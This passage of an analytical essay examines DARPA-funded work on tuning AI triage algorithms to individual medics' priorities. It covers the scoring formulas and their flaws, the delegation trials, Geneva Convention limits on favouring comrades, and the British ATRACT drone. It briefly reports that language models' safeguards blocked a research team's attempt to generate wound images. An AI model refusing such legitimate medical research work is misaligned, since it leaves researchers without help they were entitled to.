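The algorithm picks the option with the smaller distance and treats the person who tried to stop the thief. The baseline, which has no target, is told only to make the most appropriate choice and defaults to medical severity. With the same ratings, any target below 0.5 would put the thief first, and a target of exactly 0.5 would produce a tie.

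The formula does not include wounds, so as long as the merit ratings stay at 0.2 and 0.8, the tuned algorithm makes the same choice whether the thief is bleeding to death or has a sprained wrist. A medic who cares little about merit might have a target of 0.1, and her algorithm would treat the thief first even for the sprained wrist, because that option has the lower merit rating. Her indifference to merit becomes a preference for the less deserving patient. Developers could avoid this by adding medical need as another attribute, or by using merit only to decide between patients with similar injuries.

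With several attributes, the algorithm uses the ordinary straight-line distance between two points, where r is an option's rating and t the target for each attribute:

distance = √((r₁ − t₁)² + (r₂ − t₂)² + …)

Suppose the thief belongs to the medic's unit and the other person is a stranger, with affiliation ratings of 0.9 and 0.1. If the medic's target is 0.9 for both merit and affiliation, the distance is 0.70 for treating the thief first and 0.81 for treating the stranger first. The algorithm now chooses the thief, although the medic's view of merit has not changed. An irrelevant attribute does not affect the choice if the model rates every option the same on it, but even an accidental difference in the ratings changes the distances. Kitware has since added a step in which the algorithm predicts how relevant each attribute is to the case.

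Tuning can also override an order. In the case of the soldier and the enemy, the baseline cited the rules of engagement and treated the enemy first. With a target of 90 for ingroup bias, the tuned algorithm treated the soldier first. (Whether a medic may lawfully do so is another matter.)

### The alignment score and its weakness

To check whether a whole series of choices fits the target, Adams and colleagues average the attribute values of the options that the algorithm picked:

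alignment score = 1 − |average attribute value − target|

(Their poster prints the difference without the vertical bars, but the formula needs them. Otherwise an algorithm that averaged 0.5 against a target of 0.9 would score 1.4.)

Averaging an algorithm's choices before comparing them with the target hides inconsistency. Suppose a medic has a target of 0.5 because she gives merit moderate weight in every case. One algorithm picks an option worth 0.5 every time. Another alternates between 0 and 1, so it treats the wrongdoer first in one case and last in the next. Both average 0.5, so both get a perfect score of 1. A coin toss between options worth 0 and 1 would also score close to 1 in a long test. If evaluators measured the distance from the target in each case and then averaged those distances, the alternating algorithm would score 0.5.

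Targets near the middle of the scale also raise scores in another way. An algorithm's average can be at most 0.5 away from a target of 0.5, so even the worst possible algorithm scores 0.5, while against a target of 1 it could score 0. A score of 0.7 is therefore mediocre for a medic whose target is 0.5 but fairly good for one whose target is 1.

Soar Technology, which DARPA hired to measure human attributes, found another problem with single-number targets. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) report in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* that these targets squeezed scores into a range of about 0.3 to 0.5, even for decisions crafted to match the target ideally. They replaced the single number with a distribution, a smoothed curve of how often a person gives each kind of answer. They compare this curve with the algorithm's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which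 is 0 for identical distributions and, in its usual form, 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For example, before smoothing, a medic who always picks 0.5 and an algorithm that alternates between 0 and 1 have a divergence of 1 because they share no answers, even though their averages are equal.

Estimating a curve takes more answers than estimating an average. Cohn and colleagues estimated that they needed 30 to 50 questions per person per scenario, but in a trial run they had only about 12 for each attribute, which was too few. The curve also doesn't show which answer was given in which case. A medic who treats wrongdoers first only when they are dying could have the same curve as an algorithm that does so only when they are barely hurt.

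### How well the methods follow a target

Hu and colleagues' original method, now of mostly historical interest, used a system prompt (a standing instruction given to the model before the case) to describe someone with a high or low value of the attribute. The researchers sampled five answers with the prompt they wanted and five with its opposite, and counted each answer from the opposite prompt against the option selected. Their best model, Llama 2 13B, picked the labelled answer 83 percent of the time for high targets and 86 percent for low ones. Without a target, it scored about 50 percent on both.

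The test's design largely guarantees that a program given no target will average 50 percent. Each question counts twice, once with a high target and once with a low one. A program that ignores the target gives the same answer both times, so it is right once.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested four newer models in 2025 with system prompts but without the repeated sampling, and the models averaged between 66 and 75 percent. Kaleido, a model built to judge whether an option supports or opposes a given value, reached 83 percent in its largest version. It was right every time on protocol focus but only half the time on fairness, no better than a program that ignores the target. The perfect score on protocol focus rests on only six cases, because three scenarios were each counted twice, and a single mistake would have lowered it to 83 percent.

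Adams and colleagues report that the method that rates options and measures distances improved alignment scores over the baseline by an average of 31 percent. If that is a relative gain, it would raise a score of 0.60 to about 0.79. The tuned algorithm did better on most targets. But the baseline lacks the definitions, the scored examples and the formula as well as the medic's priorities, so some of the gain may come from those additions rather than from knowing the priorities.

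This method is more practical than prompting when the targets change. Six attributes with seven possible values each give 117,649 possible targets. The model can rate the options once and the formula can reuse those ratings for every target, whereas prompting requires a new system prompt and another model run for each one.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, took another route. They revised the 2024 dataset, which they considered small and prone to labelling errors, and expanded it to 200 examples that people had checked. In their method, a language model lists the options and the relevant facts, gives each fact a weight, drops those with low weights, adds up a score for each option and picks the highest. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, they report these percentages of correct answers:

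| Method | High target | Low target | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target | 85.5 | 14.5 | 50.0 |
| Target in the prompt | 88.0 | 22.0 | 55.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 87.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 |
| Majority vote of three answers | 89.0 | 49.5 | 69.25 |
| DecisionFlow | 90.5 | 68.0 | 79.25 |

GPT-4o usually chose the high option anyway, so a high target changed little. Low targets are the more informative test, and a simple prompt mostly failed it. For example, a medic who readily breaks protocol has a low target. With a simple prompt, an algorithm that did no better than the average for low targets would match her decisions in about one case in five. DecisionFlow raises that to about two in three, but the algorithm would still match her less often than a colleague who shares the model's inclinations. Using a larger model did not help by itself. Without a target, the gap between high and low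 was 22 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 64 points for a 14-billion-parameter one, and 71 points for GPT-4o.

DecisionFlow gained less with a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, beating the best rival method by only 0.4 points. Its errors also show why it helps to have a formula make the final choice. In a case about a motorway pile-up, the language model correctly calculated scores of 1.26 and 1.17 for two plans, but then chose the lower-scoring one.

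The models in these 2025 comparisons all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may need less elaborate methods. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) reports that plain-language instructions shift capable models towards stated priorities in emergency triage. These priorities concern the balance between under-triage, which leaves a serious case waiting, and over-triage, which uses scarce care on a minor one. The paper attributes much of one deployed tool's unsafe default behaviour to the lack of explicit instructions about this balance. It also shows that researchers can infer a model's implicit priorities from its choices, so a baseline model given no target still has priorities, though perhaps nobody chose them.

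In the evaluators' own tests, reported by McVay and colleagues, tuned algorithms matched their targets significantly better than baselines did on each of the four later attributes, on several pairs of attributes, and on all four together when the targets came from human participants. The advantage held for different language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek.

None of these scores measures medical competence. Bray (2025), also of Kitware, describes a separate test with more than 10,000 synthetic casualties. Each casualty has a tag from each of three standard triage protocols, marking it as immediate, delayed, minimal or expectant (unlikely to survive). Evaluators can use these tags as an answer key for each protocol and count plain mistakes.

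### Checking the numbers against the person

A target of 0.9 is useful only if it reflects a lasting trait of the medic, and not just the five answers she gave on one occasion. Cohn and colleagues therefore also gave participants established psychological tests of traits such as risk aversion, frugality and deference to rules, and looked for correlations between these traits and the proposed attributes. If people who defer to rules in the established test also choose the by-the-book answer in triage, the triage questions probably measure the same trait. This check works less well for an attribute such as search or stay, which has no obvious counterpart in a personality test.

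Their first study had ten participants, some of them laypeople. Experts scored the answers for willingness to deny care, concern for patients' later quality of life, and concern for the mission. The participants fell into distinguishable groups, but a study this small shows little more than that the method could work. The researchers then tried three other attributes, maximization, orthodoxy and sacred values, before settling for a time on the number of lives saved and quality of life.

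Cohn and colleagues also argue that behaviour can change while the underlying attribute stays the same. A medic who wants to save as many lives as possible might start with the casualties most likely to survive and turn to the critical ones later. That is plausible, but it makes it harder to refute the claim that someone has a given attribute, because researchers can explain almost any surprising choice as the same value in a new context. To make the claim testable, they would have to say beforehand which changes they expect.

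A written scenario also tells a medic who is bleeding, from where and how badly, and which actions are possible, much of which she would normally have to work out herself. On 1 October 2017, after a gunman fired on a concert crowd in Las Vegas, the nearby Sunrise Hospital received more than 200 people with gunshot wounds, and a small team had to sort them with minimal resources. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) use this case in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* to show what such decisions involve. Experts differ in how they assess a situation, when they act and what they choose. Cohn and colleagues deliberately limited their triage questions to what experts choose. Two medics who gave identical answers might still behave quite differently in that hospital if one checks every patient before starting treatment and the other treats the first person she reaches.

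One improvement to the questionnaire widened this gap. Participants in the trial run often found the situations too unclear to apply their usual strategies, so the researchers added a numerical estimate of injury severity for each casualty. This made the trade-offs easier to see and probably made the answers easier to interpret, but a medic beside a wounded soldier has no such number unless someone estimates it.

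Virtual reality offers a partial check on the attribute assessments. McVay and colleagues report that the assessments predicted what participants did in an open virtual scene, including the order in which they treated casualties, their evacuation decisions and their response to a threat. The threat is particularly useful for testing the personal safety attribute, because a medic answering questions at a desk can claim to be brave without having to act on it.

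## Whether military medics delegate to aligned algorithms

In the main test of DARPA's idea, military medical staff chose an algorithm tuned to their own priorities over an untuned one in 85 percent of forced choices, which met the Phase 2 target. McVay and colleagues report the result in undated slides for the Military Health System Research Symposium. Participants had to pick one of the two algorithms and could not choose to make the decisions themselves. Earlier studies in the programme found a less consistent effect, or none.

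### The study of 64 medics

The evaluators recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard in Richmond and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. Fifty-two were combat medics. The others were seven emergency medical technicians, six nurses, six physician assistants, three paramedics and one person whose role the slides do not specify. The analysis covers 64 people, and the slides do not explain why it omits the other 11.

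The study went roughly like this:

1. Each participant answered triage questions that measured their decision-making attributes.
2. The researchers compared the participant's answers with a set of possible targets and picked the closest target and the most distant one.
3. The participant saw decisions by an aligned algorithm tuned to the closest target, a misaligned one tuned to the most distant, and a baseline with no target.
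4. The participant rated their trust in each decision-maker separately.
5. In forced choices between the aligned algorithm and the baseline, the participant picked the one they would delegate to.

DARPA had planned to have triage professionals judge an algorithm that copied other, trusted experts, but in this study each medic judged an algorithm chosen for its resemblance to that medic. The slides list no human decision-maker as a control, so they can't show whether medics would have preferred a colleague to all three algorithms.

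### Trust and the odds of delegating

Medics trusted an algorithm more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between alignment and trust was .22 when the algorithms were tuned to a single attribute (189 ratings from 63 participants) and .23 when they were tuned to several (256 ratings from 64 participants). Alignment therefore accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in trust, which is the square of the correlation. The rest comes from other sources, such as how generously each person rates everybody.

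Alignment can correlate weakly with trust even when medics consistently choose the aligned algorithm. Suppose one medic rates her trust in the aligned algorithm at 4.4 out of 5 and the baseline at 4.2, while a sceptical colleague rates them at 2.1 and 1.9. Both would choose the aligned algorithm, a delegation preference of 100 percent. But the correlation between alignment and trust across the four ratings is only about .09, because the first medic trusts the baseline far more than her colleague trusts either algorithm. A forced choice removes the differences between generous and sceptical raters, but it can't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one.

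DARPA's goal for the alignment score was an intraclass correlation of 0.3 in Phase 1 and 0.5 in Phase 2, whereas the .23 is an ordinary correlation. Intraclass correlation is a stricter measure because it requires the two sets of numbers to agree, not merely to rise together. For example, alignment scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and trust ratings of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have an ordinary correlation of 1, but their intraclass correlation is 0.6, or 0.47 in a version that also penalises the difference in average level. Since the intraclass correlation of two measures is generally no higher than the ordinary one, the .23 suggests that the alignment score fell short of both goals, even though medics' choices reached 85 percent.

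McVay and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.75 for delegation, meaning that each additional unit of alignment multiplied the odds of choosing the aligned algorithm by 2.75. The p-value was below .001, so a relationship this strong would appear in fewer than one in a thousand studies if alignment had no bearing on the choice. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A medic with a 50 percent chance of choosing the aligned algorithm has odds of 1, and multiplying them by 2.75 raises her chance to 73 percent. For a medic who starts at 85 percent, the chance rises to 94 percent. The strength of the effect depends on the size of a unit. If one unit covers the whole range from no alignment to full alignment, the effect is moderate, but if it is the typical difference between two participants, the effect is large.

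### How certain the 85 percent is

The analysis of delegation has 256 observations, four for each of 64 people. If the 85 percent refers to all of them, participants chose the aligned algorithm about 218 times. If the 256 choices were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 81 to 89 percent. But one medic's four choices are not independent, because someone who prefers the aligned algorithm once will probably prefer it again. Her fourth choice therefore adds less information than a new participant's first.

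Statisticians correct for this by reducing the sample to an effective size. Let ρ stand for how alike one person's choices are, from 0 (no more alike than those of strangers) to 1 (always the same). With four choices each, the effective number of choices is

256 / (1 + 3ρ)

The slides give no confidence interval and no value for ρ, but several possible values show how much it could matter:

| ρ | Effective number of choices | Approximate 95 percent interval |
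|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 81 to 89 percent |
| 0.3 | 135 | 79 to 91 percent |
| 0.5 | 102 | 78 to 92 percent |
| 1 | 64 | 76 to 94 percent |

Even the widest interval is far above the 50 percent expected from random choice and the Phase 1 target of 60 percent. The data are less informative about the 85 percent target, because they are consistent with medics in general preferring the aligned algorithm either 78 or 90 percent of the time.

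The value of ρ also indicates how many medics disagree with the majority. If every participant had the same 85 percent chance of choosing the aligned algorithm each time, about 33 of the 64 would choose it all four times, 24 would choose it three times, and hardly anyone would always reject it. At the other extreme, 54 medics might always choose it and 10 never, for an overall rate of 84 percent. A commander would want to know which case is closer to the truth before ordering everyone to use the aligned algorithm.

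The 11 people missing from the analysis could also change the figure. If each had made four choices, the overall preference would fall to 80 percent if they had split them evenly, or 73 percent if they had always chosen the baseline. The latter is unlikely, because people usually drop out of an analysis for ordinary reasons such as incomplete sessions.

None of these intervals accounts for the choice of scenarios or units. The participants came from two organisations, and medics elsewhere may have different training and attitudes to software. If the baseline happened to seem to perform badly in a few triage cases, everyone who saw those cases could prefer the aligned algorithm more strongly, and recruiting more medics to judge the same cases would not correct this.

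### Earlier results in the programme

Cohn and colleagues report no significant relationship between alignment and trust in a dry run with 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics. The participants worked through scenarios in text and virtual reality, then judged anonymous decision-makers without knowing whether these were human. The algorithms were tuned to 14 to 16 targets on two attributes: a preference for saving the most lives and a preference for patients likely to recover a good quality of life.

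The dry run may have been too small. Detecting a correlation of .22 four times out of five takes about 160 independent ratings, and repeated ratings by 32 people provide less information than the same number of independent ones. The unclear scenarios and the shortage of questions probably contributed too.

In the next study, Cohn and colleagues cut each scenario to six questions, added the estimates of injury severity, and showed participants the options the decision-maker had rejected as well as those it had chosen. Alignment now predicted both trust and delegation for the number of lives saved, but the results for quality of life remained weak or inconsistent.

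The researchers then changed how they scored the attributes. Previously, experts had assigned a fixed value to each answer. In the new method, a separate group of people answered both simple trade-off questions and the full scenarios, so the researchers could see which scenario answers people with a given priority tended to choose. They used these patterns to estimate each participant's priorities. With the new scores, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

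The new scoring is more sensible than the old, because it relies more on what people do and less on what an expert thinks an answer reveals. But the researchers adopted it after the old scoring had failed for one attribute, and applied it to the same data. Researchers who try several scoring methods will sometimes find one that works by chance, so the result for quality of life needs to be tested on a new sample. The study of 64 medics doesn't provide that test, because the programme had moved on to four other attributes, including merit and affiliation with the medic's own unit.

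Summerville, Marti and colleagues presented a four-page paper, *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (2025), at an IEEE conference in May 2025. Two of them also worked on the study of 64 medics. A journal article with its conclusion as its title, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), followed online on 28 October 2025.

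Kitware reports that its aligned algorithms earned higher trust ratings than baselines and increased willingness to delegate in Phase 1, but it gives no percentage to compare with the 60 percent target. In a January 2026 post, Kitware describes the Phase 2 goal as raising the "proportion of human decisions delegated to AI" from 60 to 85 percent. This wording presents a preference for delegating as the share of decisions actually delegated, and it could lead readers to mistake the 60 percent target for a result.

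### Do explanations add to alignment?

Smith and colleagues tested whether explanations also increase trust, because a medic who sees only an algorithm's choices has to guess the reasons. Their pilot study recruited 263 civilians with no medical training, 218 from Reddit and 45 from Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. Each participant made four triage choices, then judged a synthetic decision-maker that had faced similar cases and made either the same choices or the opposite ones. One group could open an explanation by pressing a button, another saw it by default, and a third got none.

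In the group with the button, participants had 1.87 times the odds of giving a higher trust rating when the decision-maker had made the same choice they did (p = .02). The correlations between agreement and trust were .15 in the Reddit sample and .22 in the other sample, so the effect was about as weak as among the medics, or weaker. The comparison is only rough because agreement here meant making the same choice in one matching case, not having similar attributes across many cases.

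The results for explanations are less convincing. People who got none had lower odds of a high trust rating (odds ratio 0.64), but the p-value was .10, above the usual threshold of .05. Smith and colleagues still count this as support for their hypothesis. They also conclude that explanations had the greatest effect on people who already agreed with the decision-maker, but their estimates suggest the opposite. Compared with having the button, getting no explanation lowered the odds by 36 percent for people who disagreed with the decision-maker but by only about 10 percent for those who agreed. That difference could easily be chance (p = .36), so the pilot leaves it uncertain whether explanations help and whom they help.

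### When people can keep the decision

An experiment at Arizona State University gave participants the option that the medics lacked. For *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, Lee (2024) recruited 133 people, mostly from a large university, to play a doctor at a civilian clinic, and analysed the results of 132. Participants had to choose 13 of 20 patients to treat. Each patient had points for profit, relationship (how much the visit would build goodwill) and severity of illness. Participants had to aim for the highest total while keeping relationship points at least 10 above profit points.

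After choosing, participants learned that a collaborator, described as either a person or an automated system, had also made a selection. They saw the collaborator's totals but not which patients it had selected, and could adopt its selection or keep their own. The collaborators were fictional. An aligned collaborator met both goals and offered the best possible solution, while a misaligned one had an equally high total but broke the 10-point rule.

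Of the 66 people with an aligned collaborator, 39 (59 percent) delegated, while none of the 66 with a misaligned collaborator did. If Lee had instead made everyone choose between the two collaborators, people would probably have chosen the aligned one nearly every time, even though 27 of the 66 people offered its solution turned it down. Some medics who chose the aligned algorithm in DARPA's study might also have turned it down if given that option.

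The result of zero out of 66 overstates the effect of shared goals, because the misaligned collaborator's plan also incurred a penalty that participants knew about, so they could reject it on the score alone. Lee also assigned the goals, and the "aligned" collaborator did not really share the priorities of the 38 participants who put severity first in practice. Several of them did so because they thought the sickest patients should always come first in health care.

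Twenty-four participants delegated to the human collaborator and 15 to the automated one. Lee found no significant difference (p = .15), but the test compared only these two counts and left out everyone who declined to delegate. If the two aligned groups had 33 members each, the rates were 73 and 45 percent, and the standard test gives a p-value of about .02. That would be moderate evidence that people prefer to delegate to a person even when the automated system offers an identical plan.

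Some participants accepted the human's recommendation for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the plan, such as sparing the collaborator's feelings or helping the collaborator's career. Others expected to be able to discuss the reasoning with a person but not with a machine. Ten of the people with an aligned collaborator had already found the best solution, so delegating would not change their score. Five kept their own solution and five delegated.

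### The British trial

In October 2025, British military medics took part in a trial that entirely concealed the machine's involvement. Researchers from Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, and from DARPA ran the trial at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire, according to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published on 26 March 2026. They first measured each participant's priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. The priorities were the number of lives saved, quality of life, merit (such as whether to treat an injured attacker or the victim first) and affiliation with people from a similar military background.

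The participants then reviewed the responses of a "lead medic" whose priorities either matched their own or did not, and decided whether they trusted this medic enough to delegate. They learned only after the exercise that the lead medic was an AI.

Dstl doesn't report the number of participants or any results. The trial could provide the new sample that the quality-of-life attribute needs, if the researchers fix their scoring method before they analyse the data. Its question also appears to let participants refuse to delegate, unlike a forced choice between two algorithms. Dstl suggests that greater confidence in delegating could let medics triage and treat larger groups more quickly and so save lives. That is plausible, but to establish it, the trial would have to measure treatment speed and casualties' outcomes as well as willingness to delegate.

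Concealing the AI isolates the effect of shared priorities, as in DARPA's American studies. But the answers then measure willingness to delegate to a medic with certain priorities, whereas a medic in the field would know she was handing casualties to software.

Studies disagree about whether knowing that a decision comes from an AI affects people's willingness to delegate. Smith and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Bigman and Gray, which found that people prefer humans to machines for life-and-death decisions in medicine, the military and other fields. They also cite a 2022 study by Candrian and Scherer, which found that people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person because the AI seemed less likely to pursue its own interests. If Bigman and Gray's finding holds for medics, blinded trials overestimate how readily medics will delegate to an AI. A researcher could test this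 by showing two groups the same decisions and telling only one group that they come from an AI.

### The baseline, the stakes and the grounds for trust

A weak baseline would explain the 85 percent even if personal priorities played no role. McVay and colleagues report that the aligned and baseline algorithms differed more in alignment than the human participants varied in their attributes. The medics were therefore probably choosing between an algorithm that decided much as they did and one that differed from them more than a typical colleague would. They may have preferred the aligned algorithm simply because it decided like a medic.

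The odds ratio answers part of this objection, because it shows that medics' preference for the other algorithm grew with alignment. If they had rejected the baseline only because it was poor, they should have done so about equally often however closely the other algorithm matched them. But this doesn't show how much of the 85 percent depends on matching the individual. Researchers could test that by offering each medic a choice between her own algorithm and one tuned to a randomly chosen colleague. (The misaligned algorithm can't be used for this comparison, since the researchers deliberately picked the most distant target.) If medics preferred their own 80 percent of the time, individual tuning would be worth the trouble. If the figure were 55 percent, the armed forces could tune one algorithm to a group, and nobody else would need to fill in the questionnaire.

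The lack of real stakes is a harder problem, because no casualty suffered if a participant chose badly. Medics might delegate less when they could be responsible for a death, or more when they have thirty casualties and no help. Participants also didn't experience the consequences of the decisions they judged. Lee notes in a review of earlier research that people tend to expect near-perfect performance from automation and lose trust in it disproportionately after seeing it make a mistake. A preference of 85 percent might therefore fall after the first visible error. Smith and colleagues recommend experiments in military exercises and emergency drills, and studies that follow the same users over time, including after the AI has made errors.

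Even if medics delegated just as readily in an emergency, an algorithm's resemblance to them would be a questionable reason to trust it. If a medic habitually underestimates internal bleeding, an algorithm that corrects her mistake will look wrong to her, while one that shares it will look sensible. DARPA's studies try to avoid this problem by using decisions with no right answer, where it is reasonable to want a deputy with similar priorities, but decisions about real casualties mix questions of value with questions of fact. A developer could also exploit a medic's sense of agreement with an algorithm. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) warn in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* that explanations matched to users' own criteria can steer their decisions, especially when the explanations are inaccurate but plausible.

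The evaluators respond to doubts about realism mainly by citing their virtual-reality test, in which participants' questionnaire answers predicted how they treated casualties, though McVay and colleagues don't give the size of any effect. The result is useful evidence that the questionnaires measure something that influences behaviour, but it concerns how medics treat casualties themselves. A medic whose answers predict whom she will treat first may still refuse to let an algorithm make that choice. A more direct test would give medics more casualties than they can manage in the same virtual scene and let them decide, for each casualty, whether to hand the decision to an algorithm.

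## Law and ethics of letting an algorithm rank the wounded

A medic who treats a comrade ahead of an enemy soldier in more urgent need violates the law of war. Article 12 of the *1949 Geneva Convention I*, the treaty on wounded and sick soldiers in the field, provides that "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". It also forbids treating the wounded worse because of their sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinions or similar criteria. Chatham House, a London policy institute, explains that the same protection covers fighters and civilians, and an army's own wounded as well as the enemy's.

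This rule excludes two of the attributes to which DARPA's researchers have tuned algorithms. Belonging to the medic's unit (affiliation focus) and being blameless (merit focus) are not medical reasons, so a wounded attacker has the same claim to treatment as his victim. The rule bears less directly on the other two attributes. Article 15 obliges armies to search for the wounded and ensure their care, but it doesn't settle how a lone medic should divide her time between searching and treating. Concern for her own safety may limit which casualties she can reach, but it doesn't justify preferring one of two men lying side by side.

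The rule limits the reasons doctors may use to decide who is treated first, but leaves them some freedom over the order itself. One doctor may start with the patient who will die soonest and another with the patient most likely to survive, both for medical reasons. Choosing the order that saves the most lives probably complies with the rule. It is more doubtful whether doctors may favor patients likely to recover a good quality of life, because that is a medical reason but not obviously an urgent one.

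Adding medical need to Kitware's distance formula would not make a tuned algorithm lawful. Suppose a medic's targets are 1 for medical need and 0.9 for affiliation. Treating a soldier from her unit first rates 0.5 for need and 0.9 for affiliation, while treating a badly wounded enemy first rates 0.9 and 0.1. The distances from her targets are 0.50 and 0.81, so the algorithm, choosing the smaller, ranks her comrade first. The formula lets affiliation outweigh need, which Article 12 prohibits. A lawful program would have to rank by medical reasons alone. Even using affiliation to break ties would be hard to defend, since a coin toss could break them without favoring either side.

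None of this makes it unlawful to ask medics whom they would treat first. DARPA says the programme's basic questions include what makes a person trustworthy, whether it matters that an AI system reflects trustworthy people's morals and ethics, and, if so, which characteristics matter most. To answer the last question, researchers have to measure attributes on which people differ, including unwelcome ones. If every medic ignored affiliation, a study could not find out whether sharing that attribute affects trust. An army might also want the results for training, because they show how strongly its medics tend to favour their comrades.

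Using an affiliation score of 0.9 in a fielded program would instruct the program to discriminate, although in a study the same score only describes a medic. The medics' strong preference for aligned algorithms can't justify this, because a medic with an unlawful inclination could prefer an algorithm that shares it.

### Military need

Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) point out in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* that, in an acute shortage, hospital triage may separate patients who will receive curative care from those who will receive only palliative care. Military triage can do the same, but a military medical service also exists to keep an army fighting. In *Medical Ethics on the Battlefield*, a chapter of an American textbook, Beam first discusses returning lightly wounded soldiers to duty, and then triage.

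Military doctors also have to think about patients who haven't arrived yet. *How Should Access to Military Health Care Facilities Be Controlled in Conflict?* (Bricknell, Whetham et al., 2022) discusses whom an international military hospital should admit, given its duties under the Geneva Conventions and its need to support its own mission. If an algorithm keeps two beds empty for soldiers who may be wounded tomorrow, a wounded civilian may go without one today. Reserving the beds puts possible future patients ahead of the civilian, even though only the civilian is on the algorithm's list.

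Wiggins (2026), in a paper for an ethics symposium at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, describes proposals by some military writers for "reverse triage" in large-scale combat, which would give priority to the soldiers who can return to duty soonest. Suppose a surgeon has two hours, which she could spend on one critically wounded soldier who will never fight again or on four soldiers who can safely wait but would be back on duty within days. If she went by medical urgency, she would treat the critically wounded soldier first, but under reverse triage she would start with the other four. Proponents argue that winning the war quickly is the best way to heal the greatest number of people.

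The ethicist Michael Gross argues in *Caring for Compatriots* (2015) that military necessity can justify treating compatriots before enemies and concentrating resources on those who will soonest contribute to the war effort. He distinguishes medical necessity, where the purpose of medicine is to protect every patient's life and well-being, from military necessity, where its purpose also includes protecting territory, security and national honour. He writes that military necessity may "sometimes" override international law or medical ethics. By contrast, *Care to the Wounded* (2015) holds that caring for one's own and enemy wounded without distinction is a core duty of humanity.

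The case for reverse triage depends on predicting that four more soldiers at the front this week will save more lives than are lost by making one patient wait. Few surgeons could make that prediction. Either army can also use the argument, including the one that started the war. Caregivers still face a real difficulty. *Ethical Dilemmas Faced by Military Health Personnel During High-Intensity Conflict* calls the existing medical criteria insufficient because caregivers may have to choose by a patient's status, and it warns that such choices could cause them psychological suffering. It proposes training in humanitarian law and practice with simulated cases rather than a different legal rule.

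Software would make reverse triage easier to introduce and harder to notice. A program that ranked patients by "expected days until fit for duty" would serve a military goal, even though the variable looks medical and a doctor would have to estimate it. Anyone checking such a program against Article 12 would need to know why each variable is included, as well as how accurately it is measured.

### The ATRACT drone

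The British project ATRACT divides the work in almost the opposite way to DARPA's programme, which excluded sensing and automated the choice between casualties. Several British universities are developing the system, a drone that gathers information for a medic, with public research funding. Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*, describe the intended sequence:

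1. The drone finds and locates wounded soldiers with thermal and ordinary cameras.
2. It collects their vital signs and sends these, with their positions, to the medic and to a medical team at the command post.
3. AI models process the data and estimate how severe the injuries are.
4. The medic decides each casualty's triage category, treatment and priority for evacuation.

The drone then keeps monitoring the casualties, which should reduce how long the medic is exposed to enemy fire. The project is also partly a response to the use of drones in recent wars, which has disrupted helicopter evacuation, so medics may have to keep casualties alive for longer.

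Lee and colleagues do not intend the system to exceed autonomy level 3. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, level 3 is a suggestion that the person is free to ignore, while on Sharkey's it is a machine's choice that a person must approve. The framework's written rules are clearer than the number. The drone must never authorise or carry out a life-or-death clinical action, and a suitably qualified medical person remains responsible for triage and must be able to explain decisions made on the drone's recommendations.

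This is a sensible division of responsibility for decisions the medic knows she is making. But suppose three soldiers are wounded and the drone detects only two, because the third is lying under a collapsed wall. The medic ranks the two correctly, and the third bleeds to death. The delegation share is zero because she made every triage decision, yet nobody decided that the third soldier should wait. She can hardly be held responsible for his death if she had no reason to suspect he was there. Responsibility for missed casualties has to rest at least partly with the people who tested the detector and approved its use.

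Traceability is meant to let investigators reconstruct such failures, although an audit trail can show only what the sensors recorded. The project's ethics checklist calls for an audit system from design to deployment that covers the data sources, the algorithms, the models and their performance, with reasons for the choices made. Developers first complete a short quantitative check and then a longer questionnaire in which they write down their ethical reasoning. For later tests, Lee and colleagues suggest measurable thresholds for triage time, accuracy for different types of wound, and the medic's workload. These would be more useful than a general assurance that a human is in control.

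In the framework, "autonomy" refers both to the machine's freedom to act and to one of the four traditional principles of biomedical ethics, along with doing good, avoiding harm and justice. In ordinary medicine, respect for autonomy mainly concerns the patient's right to decide, but Lee and colleagues take it to require explainable outputs and oversight by clinicians. These requirements protect the medic's judgment more than the patient's, though they may be all that is possible when a drone assesses an unconscious soldier.

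One proposed safeguard conflicts with the medic's authority. An enemy could imitate a commander's voice and order the drone to ignore the critically wounded. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues propose authenticating commands and building in "non-overridable casualty priority rules". If nobody can override these rules, the medic can't either, even though Lee and colleagues elsewhere want clinicians to adapt the drone's recommendations to the situation. The designers could resolve this by having the rules block remote commands but let the medic treat casualties in a different order.

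A model trained mostly on images of light-skinned soldiers may miss wounds on darker skin, so the team has sought images of people of different skin tones, sexes and ages. Wounded people on a battlefield can rarely consent to the use of their pictures. Synthetic images are an alternative, but when the team tried to generate images of wounds with large language models, the models' safeguards blocked the attempt.

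Lee and colleagues worry about "mission drift", in which an army turns a medical drone to surveillance or targeting, because cameras that find wounded soldiers can also find healthy ones. Under Article 21 of the Convention, a medical unit can lose its protection if its side uses it for acts harmful to the enemy, but only after a warning has been ignored. An army that used triage drones to direct artillery would give its enemy a reason to distrust drones used only for triage.

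The drone had not reached testing when the paper appeared in February 2026, and the team does not plan to deploy this version. The team expects future versions to be more autonomous, perhaps fully so, but does not address their ethics. A trial would be hard to judge by survival alone. Lee and colleagues observe that losing five of ten casualties might be a poor result in a fairly safe place, while saving one of ten under fire might be a success.

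### How much software influences doctors

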